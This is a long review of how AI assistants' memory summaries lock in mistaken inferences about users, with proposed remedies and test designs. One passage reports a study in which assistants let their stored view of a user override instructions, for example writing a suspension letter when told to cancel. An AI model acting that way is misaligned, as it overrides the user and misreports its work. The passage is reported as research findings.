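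In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that mistaken entries persisted much more in conversations that mix text and images. They changed stored records to give plausible wrong values, then replayed the rest of the conversation, including every later merging of records. At the end, 80% of the 133 distortions were still in memory. The conversations covered topics such as flowers, dog breeds and warehouses, and the memory system ran on Qwen3-VL-30B.

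The 80% does not measure resistance to contrary evidence, because later parts of a conversation might never return to the altered fact, and a good memory should keep a fact that nobody has disputed. The effect on answers is more informative. The model answered 45% of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2% when the researchers had only reordered the sentences in the same records. Distortions raised the error rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 when other records or images did.

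Correct evidence elsewhere in memory can therefore outweigh a wrong record, much as later verdicts diluted early ones in Penaroza's system. A short running summary is less protected because it may mention the statistician's skill level only once.

The distortions were also hard to detect. In 97% of the wrong answers, the model quoted a distorted record as its evidence. When it checked its own answers without being told they were wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of these cases. An updater that checks "novice" only against the rest of the summary could have the same difficulty, especially if the summary also says "needs worked examples".

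### When a deleted error returns

Deleting an entry does not undo its earlier effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents that record what they did and draw general rules from those records. A mistaken rule can lead an agent to act wrongly, and the agent may then draw the same rule again from the record of those actions, even if someone has deleted the original. The paper calls this error reproduction.

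Wang and colleagues flagged rules whose use was associated with lower success on test tasks, then traced each new rule to the older rules the agent had been using when it produced the records behind the new one. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest difference was 55 percentage points. But an agent might use certain rules mainly on hard tasks, so those rules and their descendants could all be flagged without doing harm. The researchers present the result as an association, and they lack the group sizes needed to judge how reliable it is.

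They also compared agents that stored the guidance they had written for a task with agents that discarded it afterwards and kept only the original records. Discarding the guidance worked better in all four settings. The gain was 28.0 points for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, but only 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks.

Stored guidance can do harm even when it is true, for instance if it is irrelevant to the next task. In a separate test on 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with having no rules, it completed about five more tasks with the correct rules and about one fewer with the wrong ones. This is a reason to keep good conclusions as well as remove bad ones.

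A similar cycle could occur with the statistician. If she deletes the entry "novice", the chat history still contains her replies to months of simplified answers. A model that rereads those replies might infer that she is a novice, even though the old entry helped produce them.

### Fading and persistence

Experimental results on how long errors last differ partly because the experiments test different kinds of memory. When a model rewrote the whole memory at every step, as in the work of Xiao and colleagues and Choi and colleagues, errors tended to fade or eventually disappeared. Errors lasted longer when memories were stored as separate records. On this evidence, a permanent error seems less likely in a running summary than in a list of facts.

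But an error can fade without being corrected. The claim about the pot disappeared, but the notes never recorded that the pot was empty, and Choi and colleagues warn that an update which discards old errors may discard correct facts too. Rewriting can also hide where the remaining claims came from. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) found that, in tests with misinformation, systems did better if they kept the original evidence or a clear record of its source. Systems that heavily merged or rewrote their memories often made the source less clear.

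The entry "Novice in statistics" might also outlast the errors that faded in these experiments. It is short and general, so an updater with a length limit has little reason to cut it. It is also relevant whenever she asks about statistics, whereas a planted detail about one plan may never come up again.

The clearest examples of persistence do not involve personal traits. The 80% survival rate comes from conversations about scenes and facts, and the examples of the pot and the recurring rules come from simulated tasks. The tests of withdrawn support use logic puzzles and choices between candidates. Three of the studies concern users, but all three use invented conversations. Mao and colleagues found that saved claims affect later chats, Chao and colleagues found that models miss implied changes, and Xiao and colleagues found that planted errors mostly fade.

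Skill in statistics is also less clear-cut than whether a pot is empty. An updater can explain away a technical question more easily than a plain observation, which would help "novice" survive. But it can revise the skill level gradually, from "novice" to "some experience" to "advanced", whereas it has to either keep or drop the claim about the pot.

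## Ways to keep a summary open to revision

A mistaken entry becomes hard to correct in several steps, and developers have proposed fixes for most of them. The system that updates the summary can wait before drawing a conclusion from one ambiguous request, record its reasons, return to the original messages, or let the user overrule it. Researchers have mostly tested these fixes by measuring how well an assistant predicts or recalls things, so the tests provide only indirect evidence about lock-in.

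### Waiting before committing

Kim, Shah and Wang (2026) argue in *Not Yet in the Profile* that an updater should keep competing explanations of a person's behaviour out of the summary until later behaviour distinguishes between them. In their example, a fantasy fan gives a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five. The fan may be losing interest in fantasy, or may just like drawing guides less than novels. If the fan then gives a fantasy novel five stars and another drawing guide three, the second explanation looks right.

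In the Amazon book ratings studied, 6.3% of ratings were low scores for a genre that the user usually rated highly. After 64% of these, the same user gave the genre at least four stars again within ten interactions, compared with 78% after a high rating. A surprising low rating is therefore only weak evidence that the user's taste has changed, and an updater that recorded a change after every such rating would usually be wrong.

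Their system, UAPM (Uncertainty-aware Adaptive Profile Manager), keeps three texts about each user:

- The profile contains well-supported entries, each marked as general or as limited to certain situations.
- The buffer contains unconfirmed readings, with the evidence for and against each one and a note of what would settle it.
- The rulebook contains rules for interpreting this particular user, such as how much evidence a reading needs before it enters the profile.

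Each update then runs as follows:

1. A separate model predicts the user's next responses from the profile alone.
2. When the real responses arrive, the updater reads them alongside the predictions and all three texts.
3. The updater adds, edits or deletes entries in any of the texts, or promotes a reading from the buffer to the profile.
4. The predicting model receives the new profile, but never the buffer or the rulebook.

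For the fantasy fan, the buffer could hold both "losing interest in fantasy" and "rates drawing guides lower". Later ratings would let the updater drop the first and add the second to the profile as a situational entry.

Kim and colleagues trained the updater, a small Qwen model, with the help of a teacher model that, unlike the updater, could see what each user did later. They tested the updater on predicting book ratings, predicting the tags people give films, and answering questions from an online forum. The best competing method is different in each column of the table.

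| Method | Average error in book ratings (lower is better) | Correct film tags | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAPM | 0.580 | 53.1% | 0.416 |
| Best rival with a profile of the same size | 0.594 | 50.6% | 0.402 |
| UAPM without the buffer | 0.590 | 48.6% | 0.390 |
| UAPM without the rulebook | 0.604 | 48.5% | 0.397 |
| UAPM without either | 0.596 | 48.2% | 0.383 |
| Full history instead of a profile | 0.571 | 51.9% | 0.443 |

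UAPM's lead over the best rival is modest, and some of it may come from having more space, since the buffer and rulebook can add as many as 2,048 tokens of private notes to a profile of 128 or 256. When Kim and colleagues replaced the buffer and rulebook with one unstructured notepad of the same total size, film-tag accuracy was 50.4%, about halfway between the full system and the version with neither. So the structure of the notes seems to help too, at least on that task.

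The buffer mattered more just after ambiguous events. Removing it raised the error in book ratings by 0.010 overall, but by 0.032 in the interactions that followed a surprising low rating. The answer score showed a similar pattern, but the film tags did not.

The rival methods give the strongest support for caution, because their results show that updating a summary can make it worse than never updating it. On film tags and forum answers, all three methods that wrote a profile once, from the first five interactions, did better than all four that kept revising it. The fixed profiles gave 50.1% to 50.6% correct tags, and the revised ones gave 47.3% to 49.9%. For book ratings, most of the revising methods did better than the fixed profiles, so whether updating hurts depends on the task as well as the method.

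The results don't show that UAPM removes mistaken entries. On the book data, the updater made 1,122 edits to profiles and only five deletions. It put 942 readings in the buffer and promoted 21, and 739 were still there at the end. Kim and colleagues found that the updater mostly used the buffered readings as evidence for other changes. No history exceeded 105 interactions, and over several years a buffer like this would need clearing out. The updater also reads 2.5 to 8 times as many tokens per update as one that simply rewrites a profile.

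### Showing the alternatives

UAPM hides unconfirmed readings from the model that answers the user. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, do the reverse. Their system, BeliefMem, stores competing conclusions with a score for each and shows them all to the answering model. If an online service times out several times, for instance, BeliefMem keeps both "the service is down" and "the service is limiting requests", so an agent still has a reason to try again. When new evidence supports a conclusion, its score rises:

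new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − strength of the evidence)

If "novice" starts at 0.7 and two more requests each have strength 0.7, its score rises to 0.91 and then 0.97. The maximum is 0.99, so no conclusion becomes certain. But the formula treats every request as independent, so three uses of "simple words only" out of habit would raise the score just as much. New conclusions also start at 0.7 or above, which is high for a guess based on one message. Liao and colleagues say that the scores are not calibrated probabilities, but a model that reads "novice: 0.7" may well treat it as one.

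Contrary evidence has a much larger effect. If a message supports a rival conclusion, the old one drops to 0.25, however many messages had supported it. Suppose the statistician has asked fifty technical questions and "expert" is at 0.99. If the model then treats one simple request as support for "novice", "expert" falls to 0.25 and "novice" is added at 0.7 or more. This rule prevents lock-in, but the summary is still path dependent because it now favors the latest message over earlier ones.

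Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on questions about long conversations and on household tasks in a text-based simulation. It completed 59.9% of the household tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best rival. Hiding the scores from the answering model lowered this to 51.8%, and storing single conclusions lowered it to 28.7%. When the researchers planted false conclusions in the memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a version that stored one conclusion at a time. This is direct evidence that keeping alternatives helps a system recover from a bad entry, but the entries were about a simulated house, where one clear observation should usually override an old belief. In a summary of a person, a request for a simple explanation should carry much less weight.

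### Recording what each entry rests on

Waiting does not help once a mistaken entry is in the summary. Removing it cleanly requires provenance, a record of where each entry came from. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply Doyle's idea of truth maintenance to AI agents' notes. Their system links each record to the records it supports and gives every record one of four labels: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded.

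Suppose the statistician's memory contains the assumption "she asked on her own behalf", which supports "novice in statistics", which in turn led to the decision "give worked examples". When she mentions her class, PACMI would work through these steps:

1. A model compares the news with each stored record and judges whether it repeats, refines, updates or contradicts that record, or has no bearing on it.
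2. If the model judges that the news replaces the assumption, PACMI marks the assumption as superseded.
3. PACMI follows the links from there, marking "novice" as needing verification and the decision about worked examples as historical only.
4. When the assistant next answers a question, PACMI ranks active records higher and checks whether the question takes a superseded fact for granted.

The label "needs verification" is useful because it marks "novice" as uncertain without replacing it with "expert". PACMI does not check whether "novice" has other support, such as a misread p-value. If such support exists, flagging "novice" does less damage than deleting it.

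In a test with 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly and the best rival 90%. The whole difference came from questions that assumed something outdated. When it did not follow the links, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). However, each case had only six memories, and the answering model usually had access to the new evidence anyway.

The researchers did the hardest part, linking the records, by hand. A real updater would have to record the links as it wrote each entry or infer them from the text afterwards. Wang and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. PACMI also makes an extra model call for each question to check its assumptions.

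CUPMEM, the prototype from Chao and colleagues, works without stored links. When a new conversation arrives, it extracts possible changes in the user's life, then searches for old entries that those changes might affect, both on the same subject and in related areas. If the user breaks a leg, for example, it checks how they commute. A model then decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it as outdated, replace it, or mark the current answer as unknown. Marking the answer as unknown is close to a retraction, since it keeps the assistant from relying on the old entry and doesn't invent a new one.

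CUPMEM's improvement over plain GPT-4o-mini on the STALE benchmark was uneven. When a question assumed an outdated belief, CUPMEM resisted the assumption in 78% of direct conflicts and 75% of indirect ones, while the plain model scored zero on both. But when a question merely depended on the new situation, CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43%. So the assistant might keep choosing beginner's examples even after the updater has dealt with "novice".

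Both systems keep old entries instead of erasing them, which can help answer questions about the past. In the PACMI experiment, a method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of such questions correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. But old entries can also mislead the model that answers. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four statements that included the latest, correct fact. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the other statements were unrelated. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, although the prompt said that later statements replace earlier ones. The outdated versions often agreed with general knowledge and the latest ones contradicted it, which probably made the models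 more likely to choose the outdated ones. Still, describing someone in a summary as "formerly listed as a novice" may do some of the same harm as calling them a "novice". It is safer to keep an entry's history in a record that the updater can read but the answering model cannot.

### Rebuilding from the original messages

A rebuild removes the influence of the old summary because the model never sees it. In the experiments on AI agents, notes written from the full record lost less than notes repeatedly rewritten from earlier notes. In the studies of social media users, however, a running profile predicted or listed their interests at least as well as a full reread did. A rebuild therefore seems more useful for stable traits than for current interests.

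Rebuilding a summary from the full history takes far less reading if it is done periodically rather than at every message. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) gives the example of a conversation of 500 messages averaging 50 tokens each, or 25,000 tokens in all. Rereading the history at every message means reading about 6.3 million tokens by the end, because the total grows with the square of the number of messages. Rebuilding after every 50 messages would mean reading 137,500 tokens, or about 2% as many. A developer who rebuilt only when the history had doubled would need to read fewer than 50,000, but the waits between rebuilds would get increasingly long.

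A system that rebuilds the summary from past conversations can still too readily infer that the statistician is a novice, either from the same request or from their replies to simplified answers. If the system also reads the assistant's messages, it at least has the information to discount those replies.

Some systems rebuild the profile from an intermediate layer to save money. *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that stores separate facts, never changes their text, and links each one to its source messages. Every night it rewrites the user's profile from the facts that are still current. *Leto* (2026) describes a similar method that also uses summaries of past sessions. This stops drift from one profile to the next, but if "novice in statistics" is among the stored facts, every new profile will contain it.

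*From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (Xu, Sun et al., 2026) links a profile to topics, the topics to individual records, and the records to the original conversations. A model can check a doubtful entry by following the links down to what the user wrote. But the system still revises the profile from its old version, so a mistake can stay there until something prompts a model to check.

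All of these methods require the company to keep people's messages, including health worries and family quarrels that a short summary might have left out. If the company deletes the messages after summarizing them, a leak reveals less, but nobody can rebuild or check the summary.

A rebuild can also undo a user's own deletions. If the statistician deletes "novice" but her request for a beginner's explanation stays on file, the next rebuild may bring the entry back. Reglos addresses this by storing the request to forget along with the facts, so that later versions of the profile reflect it. Reglos correctly answered 78.1% of questions where a user had asked the assistant to forget something, compared with 61.3% for the next-best system, MemOS, and 11.8% for mem0.

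A stored request to forget also repeats what the user wanted forgotten. This hardly matters for a mistaken inference like "novice", and the next rebuild needs a note that the user rejected it. But for a private fact, such as a divorce, the note would preserve the information it is meant to remove. In that case the system should delete the source messages and everything derived from them, which again requires provenance. UAPM's buffer raises the same issue, and Kim and colleagues say it needs the same access and deletion rules as the profile.

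### Letting people correct the summary

The statistician knows how much statistics she knows, so her correction is better evidence than any number of guesses. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge what a model infers about them. They built a tool that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories, and eighteen regular users rated 215 of those inferences.

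The 18 participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and were mostly comfortable with them, at an average of 4.0 out of 5. But 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. About 10% of the inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 7% were accurate but uncomfortable. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so these rates don't describe ChatGPT's own summaries. Participants chose half of the inferences because they stood out, and the tool chose the rest because they were sensitive.

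Several complaints resemble the statistician's. The tool had treated details in a pasted job advertisement as facts about one participant. It had inferred an interest in acting from another participant's brainstorming for a course on acting for business. A third objected that the tool had treated a single request as a lasting habit, and wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time."

Participants wanted to correct false inferences, limit who could use accurate but private ones, and let some inferences expire when a task was over. Before deciding, they used the messages behind an inference to help them tell whether the tool had misunderstood the context or made something up. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) also asked for ways to view, edit and set time limits on memories, and had particular trouble managing information they had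 never given. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot, recommends displaying what users said separately from what the system concluded.

These controls help only people who check their summaries. A user who gets a simple answer has no reason to suspect that an entry in her summary caused it, and the entry may not appear in the part of the assistant's memory she can see. Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing people each new inference with its evidence, so that they can accept or reject it before the assistant uses it. But they acknowledge that constant review takes effort, and people who face too many requests may start approving them without reading. One compromise is to ask only about inferences that would change many later answers, such as "novice".

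When a user corrects one sentence in a summary, other entries based on it may remain. For example, she might correct "novice", but the summary could still say "needs worked examples", which the updater based on "novice". An assistant that records what each entry was based on could show her the dependent entries when she makes the correction and offer to remove them too.

### The statistician's entry before and after

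The following invented summaries show how waiting and provenance could work together. The numbers in brackets refer to her messages.

| After she | Ordinary running summary | With a buffer and provenance |
|---|---|---|
| asks for p-values explained from scratch (12) | Novice in statistics. Needs worked examples. | **Profile:** Asked for a beginner's explanation of p-values, purpose unknown (12). **Buffer:** May be a novice (12). May be asking for someone else. Her reason for asking would help settle it. |
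| asks about mixed models (40) | Novice in statistics, curious about advanced topics. Needs worked examples. | **Profile:** Adds "Asked a technical question about mixed models (40)". **Buffer:** May be a novice (for: 12; against: 40). |
| mentions the class she is preparing (58) | Novice in statistics who is preparing an introductory class. Needs worked examples. | **Profile:** Is preparing an introductory class (stated, 58). Probably wanted the beginner's explanation for it (inferred from 12 and 58). Asked a technical question about mixed models (40). **Buffer:** Empty. |

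In the ordinary summary, the updater adds a detail from each new message to the old conclusion without testing that conclusion. In the other version, the updater can use the mention of the class to explain the first request, because the summary still contains that request. It also drops "may be a novice" without writing "expert", since her messages have not established that she is one.

This version is about twice as long by the end, and someone has to decide when "asked a technical question about mixed models" is no longer worth keeping. Until the third message, the assistant also has less guidance on how to explain things to her, so it would have to judge from each question or ask her.

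If she now writes "I'm a statistician" in the summary, the updater can save that as a stated fact and record that it overrides any guess about her level. That record would be a reason not to infer "novice" from message 12 in the next rebuild.

### How much evidence should change an entry

All these remedies make a summary easier to change, and they can make it too easy. Suppose again that the statistician is an expert and that she asks for something simple in one in five of her messages. The updater switches between "expert" and "novice" only after a certain number of messages in a row fit the other label.

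| Messages in a row needed to switch | Share of the time the summary wrongly says "novice" | Average number of messages needed to remove "novice" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 10 |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 42 |

Waiting for a third message removes most of the false switches and delays a correction by only a few messages. Waiting for ten instead of five gains almost nothing and makes a mistake last four times as long. The best number depends on how consistent a person's messages are, which is why UAPM keeps separate rules for each user. When Kim and colleagues gave each user someone else's rulebook, film-tag accuracy fell from 53.1% to 51.9%. Part of this small loss may come from rules that did not match the rest of the user's notes. Whatever the number, the updater has to keep the count between updates, or messages from different updates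 will never be counted together.

Another way to balance stability and openness is to process the same history twice. *DPPM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a memory that pools all the evidence regardless of order, which suits stable traits, with one that updates step by step, which suits changes. On a test of personal preferences with the model Qwen3-4B, the combination scored 54.2%, compared with 48.1% for the pooled memory alone and 49.8% for the step-by-step memory alone. With a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, the combination was no better than the pooled memory on a second test. DPPM stores its memories as adjustments to a model's weights, so users could not read or correct them. But a written summary could use the same approach by rebuilding its description of lasting traits from the full history and frequently updating its description of current circumstances.

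Facts also need different amounts of protection. An assistant should not drop a nut allergy because the user asks for a satay recipe, or because allergies have not come up for a year. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) gives each fact a category with its own rule, so that core identity persists while today's appointments fade. When it is unclear whether a new fact replaces an old one, it shows both and notes the doubt. The danger, as with any protected set of core facts, is that the model also files "novice in statistics" under core identity. How firmly a fact is held should depend more on whether the user stated it or the model inferred it than on how central it sounds. The allergy, which the user stated, would then stay until she said otherwise, while "novice", which the model inferred, would stay only if new evidence kept supporting it.

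## How to test a system for lock-in

A developer who controls the updater can test it for lock-in with about two thousand model calls per invented person. The tests below reuse the statistician example, but any stable trait would work.

### Preparing the messages

The test starts with six messages from someone who is an expert in statistics throughout. Two ask for simple explanations and four ask moderately technical questions. All six should be dated within the same week, so that she could not have learned statistics in between. The updater should see her messages without the assistant's replies, because if those replies depended on the current summary, the evidence would differ with the order of the messages.

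Several people should first read all six messages together and agree that she is not a novice. The developer should also give the updater each simple request by itself, with an empty summary. If the updater almost never writes "novice", the mistake has little chance to form, and a good result would be weak evidence that the system avoids lock-in.

Testers can check that the updater still follows real changes by running it on a separate set of invented people whose circumstances do change. The benchmark in *Fortunate Recall* has 40 such people, each with 35 conversations over 18 simulated months. Facts about them change, expire or get withdrawn on known dates, so the right entry for any date is known.

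### The order test

Two simple messages (S) and four technical ones (T) can arrive in 15 patterns, from SSTTTT to TTTTSS. The developer should keep the order within each type fixed so that only the pattern changes. The updater reads one message at a time, and each pattern gets ten runs, for a total of 150 runs and 900 calls.

The repeats are necessary because a model can give different answers to identical input. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, measured this in an audit of 18 models that handle both text and images. They asked each question with its material in six different orders and counted how often at least one answer differed. For some questions they also repeated a single order six times. They then subtracted one rate from the other:

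order effect = flip rate across orders − flip rate for one repeated order

Correcting for random variation can greatly reduce the measured effect of order. On medical questions with several passages of evidence, Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer on 21% of questions when the order of the passages varied, but also on 15% when the order stayed the same. Only about 6 of the 21 percentage points can be attributed to order. The researchers had set the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to minimize randomness.

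Their flip rate rises with the number of runs, since every extra run is another chance to differ. With 150 runs about one person, at least one summary would almost certainly differ. It is better to compare pairs of runs, as Xu and colleagues did when they reversed the records in a memory system:

order effect = disagreement between runs of different orders − disagreement between runs of the same order

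Suppose "novice" appears in the final summary in 8 of 10 runs for each of the five patterns that begin with a simple request, and in 1 of 10 runs for each of the other ten. On average, two runs of the same pattern disagree 25% of the time, and two runs of different patterns disagree 46% of the time. The order effect is the difference, 21 points. If the order made no difference, the two percentages would be about equal.

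The order effect doesn't show whether early or late requests have more influence, so the developer also has to check which patterns produce "novice". In this example, early requests have more influence, as the hardening view predicts. If "novice" mostly appeared when the simple requests came last, the updater would be favouring recent messages or losing old ones. The intermediate summaries show whether the entry appeared early and stayed, or disappeared and came back.

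A model should also read all six messages at once, without an old summary, in each of the 15 patterns. If these summaries vary with order as much as the revised ones, the cause may be the position of text in the prompt rather than the old summary. Lin and colleagues could not rule out this explanation for their order effect.

### The seeded-error test

The order test depends on the updater making the mistake by itself. In the seeded-error test, the developer plants the mistake and measures how much evidence it takes to remove it. The test compares four versions, all of which begin after the statistician's first simple request:

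1. **Planted:** the starting summary is "Novice in statistics". Sixteen technical questions follow, one per update.
2. **Never planted:** the starting summary is "Asked for a beginner's explanation of p-values, purpose unknown". The same sixteen questions follow.
3. **Rebuild:** a model reads the first request and all the technical questions so far, with no old summary.
4. **Neutral:** the starting summary is "Novice in statistics", but the next sixteen messages are about cooking and travel.

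Running each version 20 times takes just over a thousand calls. The table gives invented results for the share of summaries that describe her as a novice.

| Messages after the first request | Planted | Never planted | Rebuild | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 15% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 8 | 60% | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| 16 | 35% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

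Each comparison tests a different explanation. If "novice" were as common in the never-planted version, the updater would be writing it whether or not it was already there. If it were common in the rebuild, the model would be inferring too much from the messages themselves. In the neutral version, the entry nearly always remains after sixteen messages about other things, so when it disappears from the planted version, the technical questions are probably the reason.

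The lock-in score is the average, over the five rows, of

share with the entry planted − the larger of the never-planted and rebuild shares

In the table, the differences are 0.70, 0.75, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.35, so the score is 0.61. A score of 1 means that the planted entry always survived and never appeared when it wasn't planted. A score near 0 means that planting it made no difference. Subtracting the larger share tends to make the score slightly low, because chance sometimes raises one of the two shares. Scores are comparable only between tests that use the same steps and equally strong messages.

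The score measures the whole system, so a high score does not prove that the updater reasons badly. If the summary doesn't record the evidence for "novice", it may be sensible for the updater to wait for several technical questions before removing the label. To check, the developer can plant "Possibly a novice, guessed from one request" instead. If the score falls sharply, the unqualified wording was making the mistake harder to correct.

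Twenty runs give only rough percentages. A true rate of 50% could easily come out as 30% or 70%. More runs with the same messages would narrow that range, but they would not show that the result holds for anyone except this statistician. After about twenty runs, adding people and traits is more useful than adding runs.

### Withdrawing the reason for an entry

For the retraction test, the statistician mentions the class she is preparing. "Novice" should disappear, and "expert" should not replace it. A second version adds a message in which she misreads a p-value. The "novice" entry now has other support, so the updater should keep it, perhaps qualified with "possibly". An updater that deletes an entry whenever someone questions it would pass the first version and fail the second, much like the models Park and colleagues tested.

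The test should run for several more updates, because a deleted entry can return. The categories Choi and colleagues used to trace the claim about the metal pot are useful for scoring. An entry may persist, become ambiguous, disappear without being corrected, or return after a correction. A developer who records only whether "novice" is in the last summary can't distinguish all four outcomes.

### Penalizing the loss of true entries

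An updater that erased the whole summary every time would get a perfect lock-in score of zero, so a reverse test checks that the updater keeps a correct entry. This test uses a real novice with the same entry, supported by ten beginner's mistakes. When she then pastes in one technical question from a colleague's email, the updater should keep the entry.

*MEMPROBE*, the test suite in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, scores the two abilities separately. Plasticity is accuracy when a memory should change, and stability is accuracy when it should stay the same. The suite combines them as a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

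balance = 2 × plasticity × stability ÷ (plasticity + stability)

| Memory system | Plasticity | Stability | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 91.1% | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Cognee | 75.0% | 88.4% | 81.1% |
| LangMem | 63.4% | 67.0% | 65.1% |
| mem0 | 28.6% | 54.5% | 37.5% |

Overall accuracy can hide such differences. LangMem and another system, Graphiti, scored 65.2% and 62.5% overall, but Graphiti was right about earlier values 96.4% of the time and LangMem 67.9%, while LangMem did better on current values. The suite has only 56 short episodes, so small gaps between systems mean little.

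In the invented data, the updater had removed the planted mistake in 65% of runs after sixteen questions. If it also kept the real novice's entry in 90% of runs, its balance would be 75%, while the balance of the updater that erases everything would be zero.

An updater that has only the entry "Novice in statistics" cannot tell the statistician from the real novice after a single technical question. It can treat both correctly at that point only if the summary also records the evidence for the entry. Running the planted and reverse tests together therefore also checks whether the summary records that evidence.

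### Testing what the assistant does

An entry may stay in the summary without affecting any answers, or it may disappear while a related entry, such as "needs worked examples", keeps the answers simple. To measure the effect on answers, the developer gives the assistant each final summary with the same question, such as how to interpret a confidence interval. People who have not seen the summaries then rate how advanced each answer is. As in the STALE benchmark, some questions should assume the old entry is true, and others should depend on it without assuming it.

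Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, uses "lock-in" in a different sense, for an assistant that lets its picture of a user override the user's current instruction. Yang tested six models and found a gap between what they concluded about a user and what they did. Most held on to positions based on the earlier conversation, but they differed in whether they acted on them. Some resisted the request, and others quietly changed the document they had been asked to write.

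The assistant's quiet changes were easy to miss in an experiment with 360 people. When told to cancel, one version of the assistant wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead. Of the people who received that letter, 75% sent it, including 11 who said they still wanted to cancel. A test that only recorded whether the user got a letter would have counted these cases as successes.

It also helps to have a second model answer from the same summaries. When *MEMPROBE* did this, most scores fell but the ranking of the memory systems hardly changed, which suggests the differences between systems came from the stored memories, not the model reading them.

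### A control with shuffled histories

An assistant's answers may change when it has a summary, even if it doesn't use the summary's details. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, separated these two effects using real people's ratings of coats and films. For each of 400 people, two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4, used 24 of the person's earlier ratings to predict how they would rate new items.

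In the main control, Gupta shuffled each person's ratings among the items they had rated. Someone who gave a wool coat five stars and a raincoat one star might now appear to have done the opposite. The items and the overall mix of ratings stayed the same. A model that used the person's opinions of particular items should therefore do worse with the shuffled history, while one that had learned only that the person is a harsh judge would do equally well with either.

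The table shows the average error on a scale from 1 to 5. Gupta tested written memories only on the coats, and Qwen produced those memories using mem0.

| What the model received | Coats, Qwen | Coats, Phi | Films, Qwen | Films, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.694 | 1.236 | 1.029 | 0.986 |
| Shuffled history | 1.218 | 1.115 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| Written memories | 1.158 | 1.059 | | |
| Full history | 1.074 | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.921 |

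On coats, shuffling clearly increased the error for both models, so they used the link between items and ratings. On films, the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. The written memories did better than no history, which a developer might be tempted to advertise, but clearly worse than the history they came from.

Most of Qwen's improvement on coats did not depend on the right links. Its error fell by 0.476 with the shuffled history and by only another 0.144 with the correct one. Some of the first drop may reflect how the models behave with no history, since without one Qwen did worse than always guessing 3, which had an error of 1.236.

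The audit does not test lock-in, because the system wrote each set of memories at once, with no later updates and no changes in taste. But its control can be adapted. Suppose one summary describes the statistician as a novice in statistics and an expert in cooking, and another swaps the two labels. If the assistant simplifies its statistics answers equally with either summary, it is either reacting to the word "novice" anywhere in the text or simplifying for everyone. Gupta cautions that a shuffle designed for ratings needs separate justification before it is used on conversations.

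Gupta also kept every failed answer in the results, counting each as a guess of 3. Of 2,800 calls, 150 did not return a usable list of ratings, including 59 from Phi when it had no film history. In a lock-in test, a blank or broken summary would look like a correction because it does not contain "novice", so the developer should count such failures separately.

Another useful check was to compare the language models with a plain statistical model. Given the same ratings and item descriptions, the statistical model beat Qwen on both datasets and Phi on films, and roughly tied with Phi on coats. The equivalent baseline for the order test is the product of the six messages' estimated strengths, which gives the same odds in every order. If an updater does worse than this calculation, the updater itself is introducing error.

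### Finding the cause

If the lock-in score is high, the developer can change one part of the system at a time and repeat the seeded-error test.

| Change | Likely cause if the score falls |
|---|---|
| Double the length limit | Lack of space had squeezed out doubts or new evidence |
| Tell the updater to keep only entries that the evidence supports | The old instructions protected existing entries |
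| Show the old messages beside the old summary | The updater could not check the entry against its source |
| Give all the technical questions in one update | The updater returned to near certainty after each question |
| Put the old summary after the new messages | The model gave more weight to text near the start |

Showing the updater the old messages is the most informative change when it fails to remove the lock-in, because the updater then has everything the rebuild has, plus the old summary. If the updater still keeps "novice" and the rebuild does not, the old entry must be affecting how the updater interprets the messages or how readily it deletes entries. Asking the updater to assess each message before it rewrites the summary would help distinguish these two effects.

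The length limit, the instructions and the visibility of old messages are worth testing in all eight combinations, because the effect of one may depend on another. For example, extra space may help only if the instructions allow the updater to remove entries. Published prompts differ in their limits and instructions. Xu and colleagues' prompt, written for a system that links a profile to its sources, sets a limit of 2,000 characters and tells the model to revise the profile "rather than rewriting from scratch". A neutral prompt is also worth including as a control, since the pilot in *The Personalization Mirage* did not have one.

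### Simulated users

Fixed messages are enough for the tests described so far, but testing whether simplified answers lead to simpler questions requires users who can react. The developer could randomly assign similar users to assistants with and without the disputed entry, then separate the effects of memory from those of replies, as Xiao and colleagues did. Testing with people is slow, so researchers often have a language model play the user.

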